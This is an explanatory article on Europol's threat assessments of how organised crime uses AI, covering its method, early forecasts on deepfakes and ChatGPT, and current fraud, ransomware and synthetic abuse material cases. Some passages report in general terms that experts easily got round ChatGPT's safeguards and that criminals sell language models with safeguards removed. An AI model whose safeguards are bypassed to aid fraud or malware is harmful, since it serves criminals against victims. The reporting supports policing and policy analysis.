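# Europol's assessments of how organised crime uses artificial intelligence

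## What are Europol's crime assessments, and how are they made?

Europol, based in The Hague, is the European Union's agency for police cooperation. It supports the police forces of the 27 member states, mainly by gathering and analysing information about cross-border crime. It also publishes regular assessments of organised crime and cybercrime, and since 2020 they have increasingly covered artificial intelligence (AI). EU governments use the broadest of these assessments to choose which crimes their police forces will fight together.

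### What Europol may do

Europol began with a 1995 convention and entered the EU's legal framework in 2009, according to the European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation* (2026). Its present powers come from the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2016/794* (2016), which has since been amended. Under this law, Europol collects, analyses and exchanges criminal intelligence, alerts member states to links between offences that concern them, helps to coordinate joint investigations and prepares threat assessments. It may not use coercive measures. Its staff cannot carry out investigative measures themselves, but they may be present when national officers do so, and may give forensic or technical help if the national authorities ask for it.

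Most of what Europol knows about crime therefore comes from national forces. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2611* (2025), the latest amendment, calls the agency the Union's "criminal information hub". Police forces send it information through SIENA, a secure network that Europol manages. The agency also learns from the cases it assists, of which there were more than 4,000 in 2025, according to Europol's *Decoding the EU's most threatening criminal networks* (2026).

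An earlier amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2022/991* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2022), gave Europol the task of following research that matters for police work and allowed it to develop, train and test algorithms for police use. The Europol Innovation Lab works in this area, studying new technologies and what they mean for crime and policing.

The law may soon change again, because on 24 June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed replacing the whole regulation. According to the European Judicial Network's *Revision of the Eurojust Regulation and EIO Directive proposed* (2026), Parliament and Council must examine the proposal before it can take effect. The Commission wants to give Europol about €1.05 billion in extra funding and a shared data space where investigators from different countries can work on the same case. Executive police powers would remain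 with the member states (European Commission, 2026).

### The publications

Four kinds of Europol publication deal with AI and crime. The broadest is the *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (EU-SOCTA), whose current edition is from 2025. Riehle (2025), in *EU-SOCTA 2025*, calls it the agency's flagship report. The Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) covers only cybercrime, and its current edition is *The evolving threat landscape* (2026). A newer series describes the criminal groups that national police forces consider most dangerous. Papers from Europol's Innovation Lab each cover one technology, such as deepfakes or language models.

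| Publication | Subject | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU-SOCTA | All serious and organised crime affecting the EU | Every four years (2013, 2017, 2021, 2025); latest 18 March 2025 |
| IOCTA | Cybercrime, including online fraud and online child sexual exploitation | Yearly; latest 28 April 2026 |
| Reports on the "most threatening criminal networks" | The groups themselves: members, methods, resilience | Every two years; April 2024 and June 2026 |
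| Innovation Lab papers | One technology at a time | Occasional |

### How Europol builds the EU-SOCTA

Preparation for the 2025 edition began almost two years before it came out. The users' new requirements date from June 2023 and the revised method from that November. Europol designs the method with an advisory group of member states, other EU justice and home affairs agencies, international organisations and the Commission, and describes the procedure in an annex to the report.

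Europol uses three layers of data. It starts with information it already holds, which police forces have sent it for analysis, exchange or cross-checking against other cases.

Europol then asks member states and third countries (countries outside the EU) to fill in questionnaires, some about particular criminal networks and some about areas of crime such as drug trafficking. Third countries report only on links to the EU or on criminal activity at EU level. Europol encourages contributors to consult authorities other than the police that hold relevant information. For the 2025 edition, it also invited private companies to contribute through its standing advisory groups, for the first time in this series.

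Europol supplements the police data with open sources, including academic research, official statistics, case examples and reports by think tanks and international bodies. An Academic Advisory Group supplied research on the causes, impact and likely future of organised crime and advised on method. Its seven members signed a commentary at the end of the report.

Europol's analysts then assess this material using a fixed set of indicators. "Descriptive" indicators only describe a crime or group, while "threat" indicators count towards the ranking. The annex lists 55 indicators, 30 of which are threat indicators.

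| What the indicators cover | Threat indicators | Descriptive indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Crime areas | 7, such as supply and demand, level of expertise | 4, such as methods, number of networks |
| Criminal networks | 9, such as profits, skills, sophistication of tools | 6, such as size, structure |
| Crime infrastructure | 6, such as corruption, violence, money laundering | 2: logistics; technological and digital infrastructure |
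| Geography | 1: reach and mobility of networks | 5, such as where the leaders live |
| Impact | 6, such as financial, health and political impact | None |
| Wider environment | 1: future evolution | 8, such as legislation, new technologies |

New technologies are among the descriptive indicators. AI can still affect the ranking through other indicators, for example when it makes a network's tools more sophisticated or when analysts expect it to change how a crime develops.

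To rank the crime areas, Europol combines three elements. One is the current threat, which it derives from the threat indicators for the crime area, the criminals involved, their infrastructure and their geographical reach. Another is the expected evolution of the crime area as the wider environment changes. The last is impact, meaning the damage to the economy, society, health, security, politics and the physical environment. Europol gives no weights for the three in the annex. The crime areas that come out highest are the "key threats", and in 2025 there were seven:

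- cyber-attacks
- online fraud schemes
- online child sexual exploitation (Europol puts "online" in brackets, since some of the abuse happens offline)
- migrant smuggling
- drug trafficking
- firearms trafficking
- waste crime

The list consists of kinds of crime, so it does not include AI. Europol instead treats AI as one of three developments common to all of them: organised crime destabilises society, it increasingly takes place online, and AI and other new technologies accelerate it.

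Before publication, member states could comment on the draft and propose amendments, so that Europol would interpret their contributions accurately. Europol also checked the draft internally for consistency, completeness, clarity and compliance.

### From assessment to police priorities

The EU-SOCTA opens each four-year cycle of the European Multidisciplinary Platform Against Criminal Threats (EMPACT), through which member states cooperate against organised crime. EMPACT began in 2010 and brings police together with customs, tax and judicial authorities, border guards, EU agencies, non-EU countries and companies. Its operations in 2024 led to more than 12,000 arrests and seizures worth €1 billion, according to the Council of the EU's *Council defines the EU's crime-fighting priorities for the next years* (2025).

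The Council of the EU's *Council conclusions on the enhancement of EMPACT and on EU crime priorities* (2025) describe how a cycle runs. Once the EU-SOCTA is ready, the Commission's staff and the member state holding the Council presidency draft an advisory paper, drawing on the EU-SOCTA and on other assessments and policies. The member states discuss the paper, and the Council, made up of their ministers, adopts the crime priorities. A general strategic plan and two-year operational action plans turn these priorities into joint operations, training and prevention work. The cycle ends with an independent evaluation.

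On 13 June 2025 the Council adopted seven priorities for 2026–2029. They follow Europol's seven key threats, with some changes. The Council grouped cyber-attacks, online child sexual exploitation and online fraud under one priority, the fastest-growing crimes in the online sphere, though each of the three has its own action plan. It combined human trafficking with migrant smuggling, added explosives to firearms, and widened waste crime to environmental crime. Drug trafficking remained a separate priority. Two priorities have no direct counterpart among the key threats: the most threatening criminal networks and individuals, and economic and financial crimes such as VAT fraud and counterfeiting.

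The Council also took up Europol's three developments, including AI, and asked for "special emphasis" on them in the plans for every priority. Europol's assessment of AI in the EU-SOCTA can therefore influence police work on drugs or firearms as well as on cybercrime.

AI can change a lot over a four-year cycle. The Council asked Europol for an interim report on new and changing threats, due halfway through the cycle, in 2027.

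### How the IOCTA and the networks reports differ

The IOCTA has a narrower base, mainly criminal intelligence from operations that Europol's European Cybercrime Centre supports. For the 2026 edition, this meant major investigations from 2025. Each edition therefore mainly describes the year before it appears. In the appendix, Europol writes that the data are primarily qualitative, meaning accounts of cases and methods more than counts. The centre's specialists add their own knowledge, and the analysts supplement this with internal reports, outside reports and open sources. The references include security companies such as Check Point and Trend Micro, the US government's cybersecurity agency and the journalist Brian Krebs.

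For the IOCTA, Europol's analysts also use indicators, which cover criminal actors and networks, the steps of the criminal process, infrastructure, financial transactions and the impact on society. But Europol mentions no questionnaire, and it does not produce a ranked list of key threats. It calls the result a "law enforcement centric view" of cybercrime. *IOCTA 2026* has four main chapters, followed by a short outlook on the coming years (Riehle, 2026). One chapter covers the services and tools that make cybercrime possible, and the others cover online fraud, cyber-attacks and online child sexual exploitation.

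Europol's account of dark web markets, the hidden online shops for drugs and stolen data, illustrates how a case becomes part of the assessment. In June 2025, police in several countries shut down Archetyp Market, a drug marketplace with more than 600,000 users and at least €250 million in transactions, with Europol's support. Europol describes the case in a box and covers what followed in the main text. Two other large markets closed soon afterwards, and a new one, BlackOps, opened in July and had almost 64,000 listings by the end of November. Europol infers from this that users move to other markets when a popular one disappears.

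Europol collects information for its networks reports group by group. The 2024 edition covered 821 networks, and in June of that year the Council asked for an update every two years. For the second edition, national police forces reviewed the 821 networks and stated whether each was still among the most threatening, and if not, why. They then added new networks, and Europol added what it knew from the investigations it supports. Hess (2026) covered the second edition for Euronews on 26 June 2026, in *New Europol report delves into EU's most threatening criminal networks*.

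The new total was 731 networks, including 198 from the earlier list and 533 additions. Each country decides how many networks to submit and by what criteria, according to its national priorities, so Europol describes each dataset as a snapshot. If a country sent no update on a network, Europol counted that network as no longer among the most threatening. Europol cautions that the fall from 821 to 731 does not by itself show that the threat has shrunk. The findings will be used in the 2027 interim report.

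### Terms in the reports

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that can write, translate, converse and produce computer code. It is one kind of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. A deepfake is sound, an image or a video made or altered with AI to imitate a real person. Synthetic child sexual abuse material is child sexual abuse imagery made or altered with AI. Europol distinguishes fully synthetic images, which usually start from a written description, from partially synthetic ones, which start from an existing picture.

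Agentic AI plans and carries out a series of steps with little or no human direction. When Europol applies the term to crime, it means systems that can run a criminal operation, such as a fraud, from beginning to end.

Other terms predate the current wave of AI. Social engineering means deceiving people into handing over money, information or access, for instance with an email that seems to come from their bank. In business email compromise, a criminal hijacks or imitates a company mailbox to redirect payments. This is called CEO fraud if the criminal poses as the chief executive. Crime-as-a-service means selling or renting criminal tools and services to other criminals, who can then commit crimes beyond their own skills. Europol's examples include money laundering, transport, violence and ransomware, which is software that locks up or steals a victim's data for ransom.

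## What did Europol warn of when deepfakes and language models were new?

Between 2020 and 2023, Europol published three reports on how criminals might use AI, one of them with partners. It then covered the subject at length in its 2024 cybercrime assessment. The early reports are largely forecasts, because in 2020 there was little criminal use of AI to describe.

### The 2020 report with Trend Micro and UNICRI

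On 19 November 2020 UNICRI (2020), the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, announced *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, a joint report with Europol and the security company Trend Micro. Three of its seven authors were from Trend Micro, two from UNICRI and two from Europol's European Cybercrime Centre. They drew on their organisations' own research and on a workshop in March 2020, whose participants included members of an international cybercrime taskforce, the International Criminal Court and the Centre's advisory groups.

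The authors separated what criminals were already doing with AI from what they might do later, and wanted documented cases or research for the former. To find current uses, they looked for malware that used machine learning. They wrote detection rules for three popular machine-learning toolkits, ran them on VirusTotal, an online service that analyses suspicious files, and found none after removing false positives. They also searched Trend Micro's records for malware that connected to AI services in the cloud and found none, which they suggested was because of cost and the risk of exposure. They added that this kind of search cannot prove that no such malware exists.

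Underground forums had more examples, although there were still few discussions. Much of what was offered or discussed was meant to fool automated checks rather than people. Sellers charged about US$54 a week for software that solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. Others advertised bots that imitated human listeners on Spotify to make money from songs, and a tool that could clone a voice from a five-second recording. Forum users also discussed password guessing and cheating at online games.

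The authors expected criminals to use language models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in June 2020, to write phishing emails in less common languages. These emails trick readers into giving up passwords or money. The authors also wrote that a model could imitate a chief executive's writing style from a few samples and produce working code from a plain description, which would help malicious people with little technical skill. They thought GPT-3 could be "the next deepfake" in terms of impact.

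Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol also expected scams to become partly automated. If software handled the first three email exchanges with each target, a scammer could spend time only on the people who were easiest to deceive. Scammers could also phone a target using the cloned voice of an acquaintance, claiming to be stranded abroad and in need of money. Some forecasts were further from everyday crime, such as road markings that trap self-driving cars and insider trading hidden in a bank's algorithms. The three organisations also assumed that criminals would soon obtain tiny face-recognising drones carrying explosives.

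### The 2022 report on deepfakes

*Facing reality?* was the first analysis of a new technology published by Europol's Innovation Lab. It came out on 28 April 2022, according to eucrim's *Europol Report Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology*. The Lab had held three foresight exercises in which more than 80 law enforcement experts discussed what would affect their work up to 2030, and deepfakes were among their main worries. The Lab's staff added desk research, material from partner organisations and expert advice. The report's examples came from news reports, security companies and academic studies, not from Europol's own investigations.

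The report includes a list of eleven harmful uses of deepfakes, which Europol took from the 2020 report. It looked more closely at four:

- **Disinformation.** Europol's examples were a fake emergency alert, a fake recording of an election candidate, and a video that damages a company's share price. It also described a video, shown on a hacked Ukrainian news site, in which President Zelenskyy appeared to tell soldiers to surrender. Nobody had yet verified that this was a deepfake, Europol cautioned.
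- **Non-consensual pornography.** Here there were figures. Sensity, an Amsterdam company that tracks deepfakes, found in 2019 that 96% of the fake videos it studied were of this kind.
- **Document fraud.** Software can blend two faces into one passport photo that resembles both the rightful holder and the person who wants to travel on the document. Europol wrote that there was no reliable way to detect this.
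- **Deepfakes as a service.** Few criminals could make a good deepfake themselves, so Europol expected them to pay specialists. One had offered US$16,000.

Europol gave less space to fraud against companies, but cited a case in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice and got an employee to transfer US$35 million. It also warned that a fake video could send police after the wrong suspect, and that courts would have to check recordings they had previously trusted.

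Europol considered it "highly likely" that criminals would use deepfakes more in the months and years ahead. It expected software to produce full-body deepfakes and real-time impersonations in the near future. At the time, a trained person could spot the vast majority of deepfakes by eye, from signs such as blurring around the face or a lack of blinking.

### The 2023 report on ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Innovation Lab published Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023) on 27 March 2023. The Lab chose ChatGPT because it was the best-known and most widely used language model open to the public. It held hands-on workshops with Europol experts in operational analysis, organised crime, cybercrime, counterterrorism and information technology. The experts looked at how criminals could abuse the system and how it might help investigators.

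The workshops used GPT-3.5. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-4, in March 2023 and described it as less likely to answer harmful requests. Europol therefore retested the criminal uses its experts had identified and found that all of them still worked with GPT-4. Some of the potentially harmful answers were more advanced than those from GPT-3.5. The experts also found that users could get round ChatGPT's safeguards, often easily.

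The public version does not give the number of workshops, requests or successful answers, though Europol also wrote a longer version for police only. The exercise showed what the model would produce when experts asked, but not how much further a criminal would get with ChatGPT than with a search engine. Europol acknowledged that all the information was already freely available on the internet, but argued that a beginner could learn about an unfamiliar crime, whether burglary, terrorism, cybercrime or child sexual abuse, much faster by asking ChatGPT for specific steps and following up with questions.

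Europol's most immediate worry was that language models could write fluent text. People had often recognised mass phishing emails by their spelling and grammar mistakes, or by their vague and inaccurate content. With ChatGPT, a fraudster with only basic English could write a convincing message in the name of a bank or company, and easily adapt it to investment fraud, business email compromise or CEO fraud. They could also generate fake social media comments to make a bad investment look popular. Europol expected such fraud to become faster, more believable and much larger in scale.

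ChatGPT could answer a message in context and imitate how a particular person or group writes. This matters in CEO fraud, where the employee who receives the request may know how the real chief executive writes. Europol also saw this ability as useful for propaganda and disinformation, since a user could produce many messages supporting one narrative with little effort.

Europol's third worry was that ChatGPT could already write basic malicious code, such as phishing pages, for someone with no technical knowledge. Europol cited a December 2022 demonstration in which the security company Check Point used ChatGPT to build a complete attack, from the deceptive email to control of the victim's computer. GPT-4 was better at understanding code and correcting errors. Europol called this help "invaluable" to a potential criminal with little technical knowledge, and expected more skilled criminals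 to use it to refine or automate their methods.

Europol also noted that ChatGPT often gave plausible but wrong answers, that most of its training data went no further than September 2021, and that the malicious tools it produced were still simple. Europol based its forecasts on the expectation that later models would be better. It thought companies would combine chatbots with systems that make deepfakes. It also foresaw "dark LLMs", language models without safeguards that criminals might host on the dark web, and wrote that these could become a key criminal business model.

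The Innovation Lab sent the report to police forces, including Ireland's, according to The Journal's *ChatGPT's ability to draft realistic texts makes it tool for scammers*. On 4 May 2023, Europol passed it to the member states' delegations in the Council.

### AI in the cybercrime assessments of 2023 and 2024

The IOCTA is based mainly on investigations, so it is a useful check on reports based on workshops. Europol published the 2023 edition on 17 July (Riehle, *IOCTA 2023*, 2023), less than four months after the ChatGPT report. The edition's seven themes include stolen data, repeat victims and criminal profits, but none is AI (CyberAlert.cy, *Europol's 9th Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) has been released*, 2023). Most of the information behind this edition would have predated ChatGPT or followed its release by only a few months.

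A year later, by contrast, Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2024* (2024), which covers 2023, included AI among the main threats. The agency's director, Catherine De Bolle, wrote that AI was already becoming a common part of cybercriminals' toolbox. Europol described the use of AI in fraud, cyber-attacks and child sexual exploitation, but gave few cases. Only one of the twelve police operations and investigations that it set apart in boxes involved AI. In that case, Spanish police investigated minors, some of them under 14, on suspicion of using an AI application to turn photographs of at least 22 girls into sexual images, which then spread widely online.

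Under the heading "AI-assisted cybercrime has only just begun", Europol forecast more language models without safeguards and more AI-made advertisements for fraudulent investments. It also expected offenders to groom children in almost any language and use deepfakes for sexual extortion. People with limited technical skill would be able to carry out cyber-attacks and fairly sophisticated frauds.

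### How the forecasts turned out

Several of the earlier forecasts had come true, at least in part, by the time Europol wrote the 2024 assessment.

| Forecast | Made in | What Europol reported in the IOCTA 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models write convincing fraud emails | 2020, 2023 | Dark web services help fraudsters to write phishing emails |
| Criminals offer chatbots without safeguards | 2023 | Such models are increasingly on offer, on the dark web and the open web |
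| Fraudsters use cloned voices | 2020, 2022 | Cloned voices in CEO fraud attempts and in "shock calls", a form of mass telephone fraud |
| Fake images defeat identity checks | 2020, 2022 | A dark web service sells AI-made identity documents for opening accounts |
| Unskilled people produce malicious code | 2020, 2023 | Unfiltered models can help criminals to write and debug code; attacks by unskilled people remain a forecast |
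| Real-time, full-body deepfakes | 2022 | No case |

Europol's forecast about dark LLMs was the most accurate. It was specific, and Europol reported a growing supply within about a year. The record on documents is more mixed, because the 2022 report concentrated on blended passport photographs, while the service in the 2024 assessment, an example Europol took from a 404 Media news report, sold wholly fake documents for online checks. Europol gave no number of cases for most of these developments, so the table shows that a practice had appeared but not how common it was.

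Europol underestimated synthetic child sexual abuse material. In 2022, child sexual exploitation was one of eleven uses that Europol listed, but not one of the four it examined. In the ChatGPT report, it appeared mainly as a subject an offender could seek information about. By 2024, AI-made abuse imagery had its own section. Europol wrote that this imagery was becoming harder to tell from genuine material, and that investigators would find it harder to identify real victims.

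Europol put disinformation first in 2022 and gave it a prominent place in 2023, but the EU-SOCTA 2025 does not list it among the key threats. This is only a rough test of the earlier warnings, since much disinformation comes from states or political groups and a report on organised crime would not rank it. The IOCTA 2024 does not mention the self-driving car traps or explosive drones of the 2020 report, though drone attacks would fall largely outside a report on cybercrime.

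The general forecast that AI would spread through many kinds of crime matches Europol's view in the EU-SOCTA 2025. The 2020 idea of software that handles the first few emails of a scam now seems modest compared with agentic AI.

### The 90% estimate

Other writers often cite Europol's 2022 deepfake report for the estimate that up to 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. Europol attributed the estimate to "experts", but its footnote cites only Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, and Europol added no calculation of its own. The book predates ChatGPT, so the estimate could not have accounted for the boom in language models that followed.

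The share covers all synthetic media, not just deepfakes or criminal uses. Europol defined synthetic media as media generated or manipulated with AI, and wrote that most of it serves games, better services or quality of life. By that definition, a holiday photograph retouched by a phone's AI could count. The share would also depend on whether it measures web pages, posts, videos or viewing time, which Europol did not specify.

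The same report also cites an actual count by Sensity, which found 85,047 deepfake videos online in December 2020, a number that was doubling every six months. Had that pace continued for six years, there would be about 350 million by December 2026. But there is no total number of videos to compare this with, so it cannot be used to confirm or refute a percentage.

Measuring the share of AI-made content directly is difficult because someone must first recognise that content. In 2022 Europol explained that detection software learns from known deepfakes and may miss those from newer systems. A year later it described the accuracy of tools for detecting AI-written text as "very low". The reliability of any measurement for 2026 that uses such tools depends on how much they have improved. A figure for new web articles would also not give the share for video or for the internet as a whole.

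## What does Europol say criminals now do with AI?

In the EU-SOCTA 2025, Europol calls AI a "catalyst for crime" because it lets people commit offences they previously lacked the skill to commit. Europol also calls AI a driver of "criminal efficiency" because it lets a group reach more victims with fewer resources.

The first claim is mainly about digital crime. With generative AI, a criminal can write to victims in several languages, produce malware, imitate someone's voice or face, or make child sexual abuse imagery. Europol writes that tools for voice cloning and live video deepfakes are easy to get and require no particular technical skill. The second claim is about automation. If software runs a phishing campaign, the same few people can approach more targets and choose them more precisely. Both claims also cover "other new technologies", and part of the passage on the catalyst is about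 cryptocurrency.

A year later, in the IOCTA 2026, Europol emphasised speed more. Police reports from 2025 showed that online fraud, once notable mainly for its volume and variety, had also become faster. Europol uses the term "velocity gap" for how far police lag behind criminals. In its June 2026 networks report, Europol restated both claims in one paragraph but did not say how many of the 731 networks use AI.

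Europol describes a police case for some of its more specific statements. It presents others as current practice without describing a case, and the rest are about what it expects to happen.

| Crime area | Shown in a case | Stated as current practice | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online fraud | None | Personalised messages, call scripts, voice bots, cloned voices in CEO fraud | More convincing romance fraud; false documents for subsidy and customs fraud |
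| Cyber-attacks | None | Phishing texts, code assembly, AI features for ransomware affiliates, altered language models | Sorting stolen data, negotiating ransoms, finding software weaknesses |
| Child sexual exploitation | Sale of synthetic abuse material (Danish-led case) | Growing volume of such material; more convincing grooming | Greater variety and severity of abuse |
| Recruitment of young people | None | None | One general forecast |
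| Firearms trafficking | None | Easier access to weapons | Easier and more precise production |
| Drugs, migrant smuggling, waste | None | None | Unspecified uses "on the horizon" |

Of the 18 case examples in the EU-SOCTA 2025, one involves AI. The IOCTA 2026 has eight police cases in boxes, and the only one that involves AI is the same investigation. Europol may know of other cases that it has not published.

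### An investment fraud, from first contact to payment

Europol considers fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime and describes more uses of AI in fraud than in any other area. Investment fraud, in which criminals sell worthless or non-existent investments, is one of the most common types. Europol's three reports together show how such a scheme works and where criminals use AI, though no single case covers every step.

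The fraudsters first need telephone numbers and online accounts that do not lead back to them, and Europol does not mention AI in describing how they get these. They can rent a SIM farm, a collection of devices that each hold hundreds of SIM cards. In October 2025, police in four countries arrested seven Latvians who had run one with at least 1,200 devices and 40,000 cards. Customers had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts. To supply such a farm, associates travel to countries where they can buy SIM cards in bulk, and someone then transports the cards to the farm.

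Fraudsters can also buy stolen personal data, which criminals often sell several times. The IOCTA 2025, *Steal, deal and repeat*, is about this trade. Thieves get the data through phishing or with infostealers, programs that collect passwords and other information from infected computers. AI can help write the phishing messages, but a stolen customer list is just as useful without AI.

Fraudsters now usually first reach people through an advertisement on social media, a news site or a search engine, and less often through an unexpected phone call. According to Europol, networks outside the EU use generative AI to personalise their stories and to target people in the EU quickly and in large numbers. The EU-SOCTA adds that fraudsters use it to work topical subjects into realistic stories. But much of their reach also comes from advertising platforms, which carry their offers across borders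 and languages.

Many people who respond to a scam advertisement will never pay. Europol writes that fraud centres increasingly use voice bots to question very large numbers of potential victims, and that staff take over only with those who seem promising. This resembles the 2020 forecast of software that would handle the first few emails of a scam, except that the bots work by telephone. Europol presents the bots as current practice but does not say which networks use them or how many potential victims they have screened.

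The staff then have to win the victim's trust. Europol writes that AI produces conversation scripts for them, but again cites no case. The cases it does describe involve a lot of human work. In 2026, police dismantled a network with several call centres in Albania and about 450 employees, who worked in teams under team leaders. They often called victims in the victims' own language and persuaded them to transfer more and more money. The total damage was at least €50 million. Europol also reports that fraud networks have set up hubs in some member states to recruit call-centre staff who are fluent in EU languages, so machine translation has evidently not made such staff unnecessary.

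When the victim pays, the money often goes to a money mule, someone who receives it in their own account and passes it on for a commission. One network that defrauded millionaires with cryptocurrency investments had two other networks do this. Criminals may also move the money quickly between cryptocurrencies or invest it in property. In the EU-SOCTA, Europol names "AI-driven automation" among the technologies that help hide such transactions, but does not explain what the AI does. The methods it describes in detail, such as mules, shell companies and services that mix many people's cryptocurrency, do not depend on AI.

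In this scheme, AI helps mainly with the advertisement, the first call and the script. The rest depends on rented equipment, stolen data and people. Several member states report that fraud against the elderly is increasing. This fraud can be even more labour-intensive. One member of the network telephones the victim, and another poses as an authority figure and goes to the victim's home to collect cash or jewellery.

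The networks report does not show whether AI has reduced the number of people needed to carry out a fraud. Europol counted 51 networks involved in online fraud, most of them newly reported. The 731 networks in the report have more than 400,000 members in total, compared with almost 80,000 in the 2024 report. The increase is mainly due to a few very large networks in cyber-attacks and online fraud, and most networks have no more than 50 members. These totals are weak evidence about staffing because networks joined and left the list between the two editions.

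### CEO fraud and other impersonation

In business email compromise, criminals read a hijacked mailbox to copy the company's style and attach a convincing invoice with a different bank account number. Europol writes that language models make such emails easy to generate, and that criminals now use deepfakes in CEO fraud.

The EU-SOCTA chapter gives no example of this, although Europol's 2022 deepfake report cited one from outside Europol's own investigations. The IOCTA 2026 repeats that AI has made both kinds of fraud more realistic. It adds that fraudsters use AI to pose as bank helpdesk staff or police officers, but gives no examples either.

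For other kinds of fraud, Europol mostly makes predictions. Romance fraudsters pretend to love their victims and then ask for money. Europol expects this crime to grow with the help of cloned voices, deepfakes, translation and scripts written by language models. It also warns that criminals may use AI to produce fake identities and false documents cheaply when they apply for subsidies or import goods. People now make more applications online, so an official may never meet the applicant.

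Europol is less clear about agentic AI. It calls the technology "a developing driver for crime" in the fraud chapter of the IOCTA 2026, but writes in the outlook that cybercriminals have already begun to use it.

### Cyber-attacks

The EU-SOCTA 2025 reported that phishing campaigns already contained AI-generated content, and that AI tools, together with leaked source code, had sped up the development of new ransomware. Most of its statements about AI in cyber-attacks were predictions. Europol expected attackers to use AI to find weaknesses in software, sort stolen information and automate ransom negotiations. It also said AI could learn to imitate a person's mannerisms, writing style and background knowledge, which would help an attacker deceive that person's colleagues.

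By April 2026, Europol was making more of its claims in the present tense. It observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025, many of them short-lived. It says operators can change course easily because they can use leaked code, AI-powered tools for assembling code, and platforms that rent out ready-made ransomware. Europol lists the three together, so readers can't tell how much AI contributes.

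On ransomware rental platforms, a core group develops the ransomware and runs the infrastructure, while other criminals, called affiliates, carry out the attacks and hand over a share of the ransom. The core groups compete for affiliates, and Europol writes that they increasingly offer functions that use AI. It does not say what these functions do or which groups offer them.

In August 2025 the ransomware group DragonForce offered a service similar to the sorting of stolen data that Europol had forecast. It offered to analyse the data its affiliates had stolen and to prepare call scripts and letters to pressure the victim, for a fee that can exceed 20% of the ransom. Europol does not say that DragonForce uses AI for this, so the service cannot count as an example of criminals using AI.

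Europol says the altered language models it foresaw in 2023 are now an established product, and it describes the dark web as an important hub for them. Some sellers build their own models, while others remove the safeguards from commercial ones. Criminals can also give a model material about a particular kind of crime to make its answers more accurate. Europol's source for the trade is a November 2025 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It gives no number of buyers and does not link any attack to such a model.

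Criminals do not always need these products. Europol cites industry information that fraudsters frequently rely on public language models whose safeguards they have bypassed. It describes this reliance as a weakness for the criminals, presumably because the company running a model may notice the misuse and block it.

Europol describes cases in which people with little technical knowledge carried out cyber-attacks by renting what they needed. The ransomware provider Phobos let customers adapt an attack with minimal expertise. Booter services, which flood a website with traffic for a fee, are also easy to use, and Europol describes a police operation that targeted more than 75,000 of their users. Europol does not attribute either example to AI. Because crime-as-a-service had already lowered the skill needed for an attack, any further effect of AI is hard to isolate.

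### Synthetic child sexual abuse material

The one investigation involving AI that Europol describes in both assessments began in Denmark. A 28-year-old Danish man produced AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sold access to it through an online platform for a small monthly fee. Subscribers could also join a community of about 1,500 members, who exchanged advice on using the technology and avoiding detection. Europol says the customers came from 29 countries.

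Police first arrested the man in Denmark in 2024. Danish authorities led the investigation, which involved 19 countries and had Europol's support. Coordinated action in 2025 identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests. Europol had already reported the arrests in the EU-SOCTA, where it called the investigation one of the first into fully AI-generated material.

The case gives some support to both of Europol's general claims. One man supplied a large international group with material he had made himself. But the members exchanged technical advice, so skill still mattered when using the tools.

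Europol writes in both assessments that accessible AI tools have "multiplied the volume" of abuse material online, but it gives no count, which makes the claim harder to assess. The clearest figures in the IOCTA chapter are for a different crime, financial sexual extortion, in which offenders threaten to share children's intimate images unless the children pay them. Reports of this crime to the US child protection organisation NCMEC rose from 13,842 in the first half of 2024 to 23,593 in the first half of 2025. Europol does not attribute this increase to AI.

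Synthetic material also complicates the search for real victims, as Europol had warned in 2024. A partially synthetic image may show a real child, even if the abuse in it never took place. Europol adds that AI has made offenders better at grooming, which means winning a child's trust to abuse them, but it doesn't describe any cases.

In the networks report, member states named only two networks involved in child sexual exploitation, and neither was the Danish platform. This low number does not mean that the threat is small. Europol explains that these offenders often fall outside national definitions of organised crime, and that authorities mostly do not investigate them as criminal networks.

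### Recruitment of young people

Criminal networks recruit teenagers, and sometimes children, to carry drugs, move money or commit violence. In the EU-SOCTA, Europol attributes this to social media and messaging apps, where recruiters can stay anonymous and write in a style that appeals to young people. The recruiters use coded language, turn tasks into games and glorify a life of luxury and violence. Europol does not mention AI in this passage.

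The networks report gives a similar account. Europol found that about 6% of the networks, roughly four dozen, exploit young people. Recruiters for violent crimes reach them with memes, coded language and game-like tasks. In one case, police arrested two 18-year-olds in western Sweden on suspicion of recruiting youngsters for killings in Sweden and Denmark. Europol does not mention AI when describing this case or the recruiters' methods.

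The EU-SOCTA comes closest to linking AI with the recruitment of young people in a general forecast. Europol lists five tactics that criminal networks share, including the exploitation of young people, corruption and money laundering, and writes that technology and AI will further strengthen them. It does not explain how AI would do this for recruitment. A recruiter could presumably use a language model to write to teenagers in their own slang, but neither the forecast nor the passages on recruitment give an example of this.

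### Drugs, smuggling, waste and weapons

Four of the seven key threats mainly involve moving people or goods. Europol writes in the conclusion of the EU-SOCTA that parts of these crimes, especially recruitment, communication and sales, are moving online, and that "relevant use cases of AI are on the horizon".

The chapters on drugs, migrant smuggling and waste describe plenty of technology but no specific use of AI. Cannabis growers control humidity automatically and run some equipment remotely. Migrant smugglers advertise successful crossings on social media and plan journeys with ordinary map and booking apps, while waste traffickers find partners through websites. Drug trafficking is the main activity of 36% of the networks in the June 2026 report, far more than any other crime. So for a large part of organised crime, Europol's statement that AI accelerates crime is still mainly a forecast.

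In its chapter on weapons, Europol expects AI to improve designs for 3D-printed guns and make it easier to find out how to convert weapons. But in a summary earlier in the same report, it says in the present tense that AI and other technologies lower the barriers to obtaining weapons. The case described in the chapter is more conventional. A man arrested in Poland had bought weapon kits in Austria, added the missing parts and sold the finished guns to criminal networks.

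## How well does the evidence support Europol's claims?

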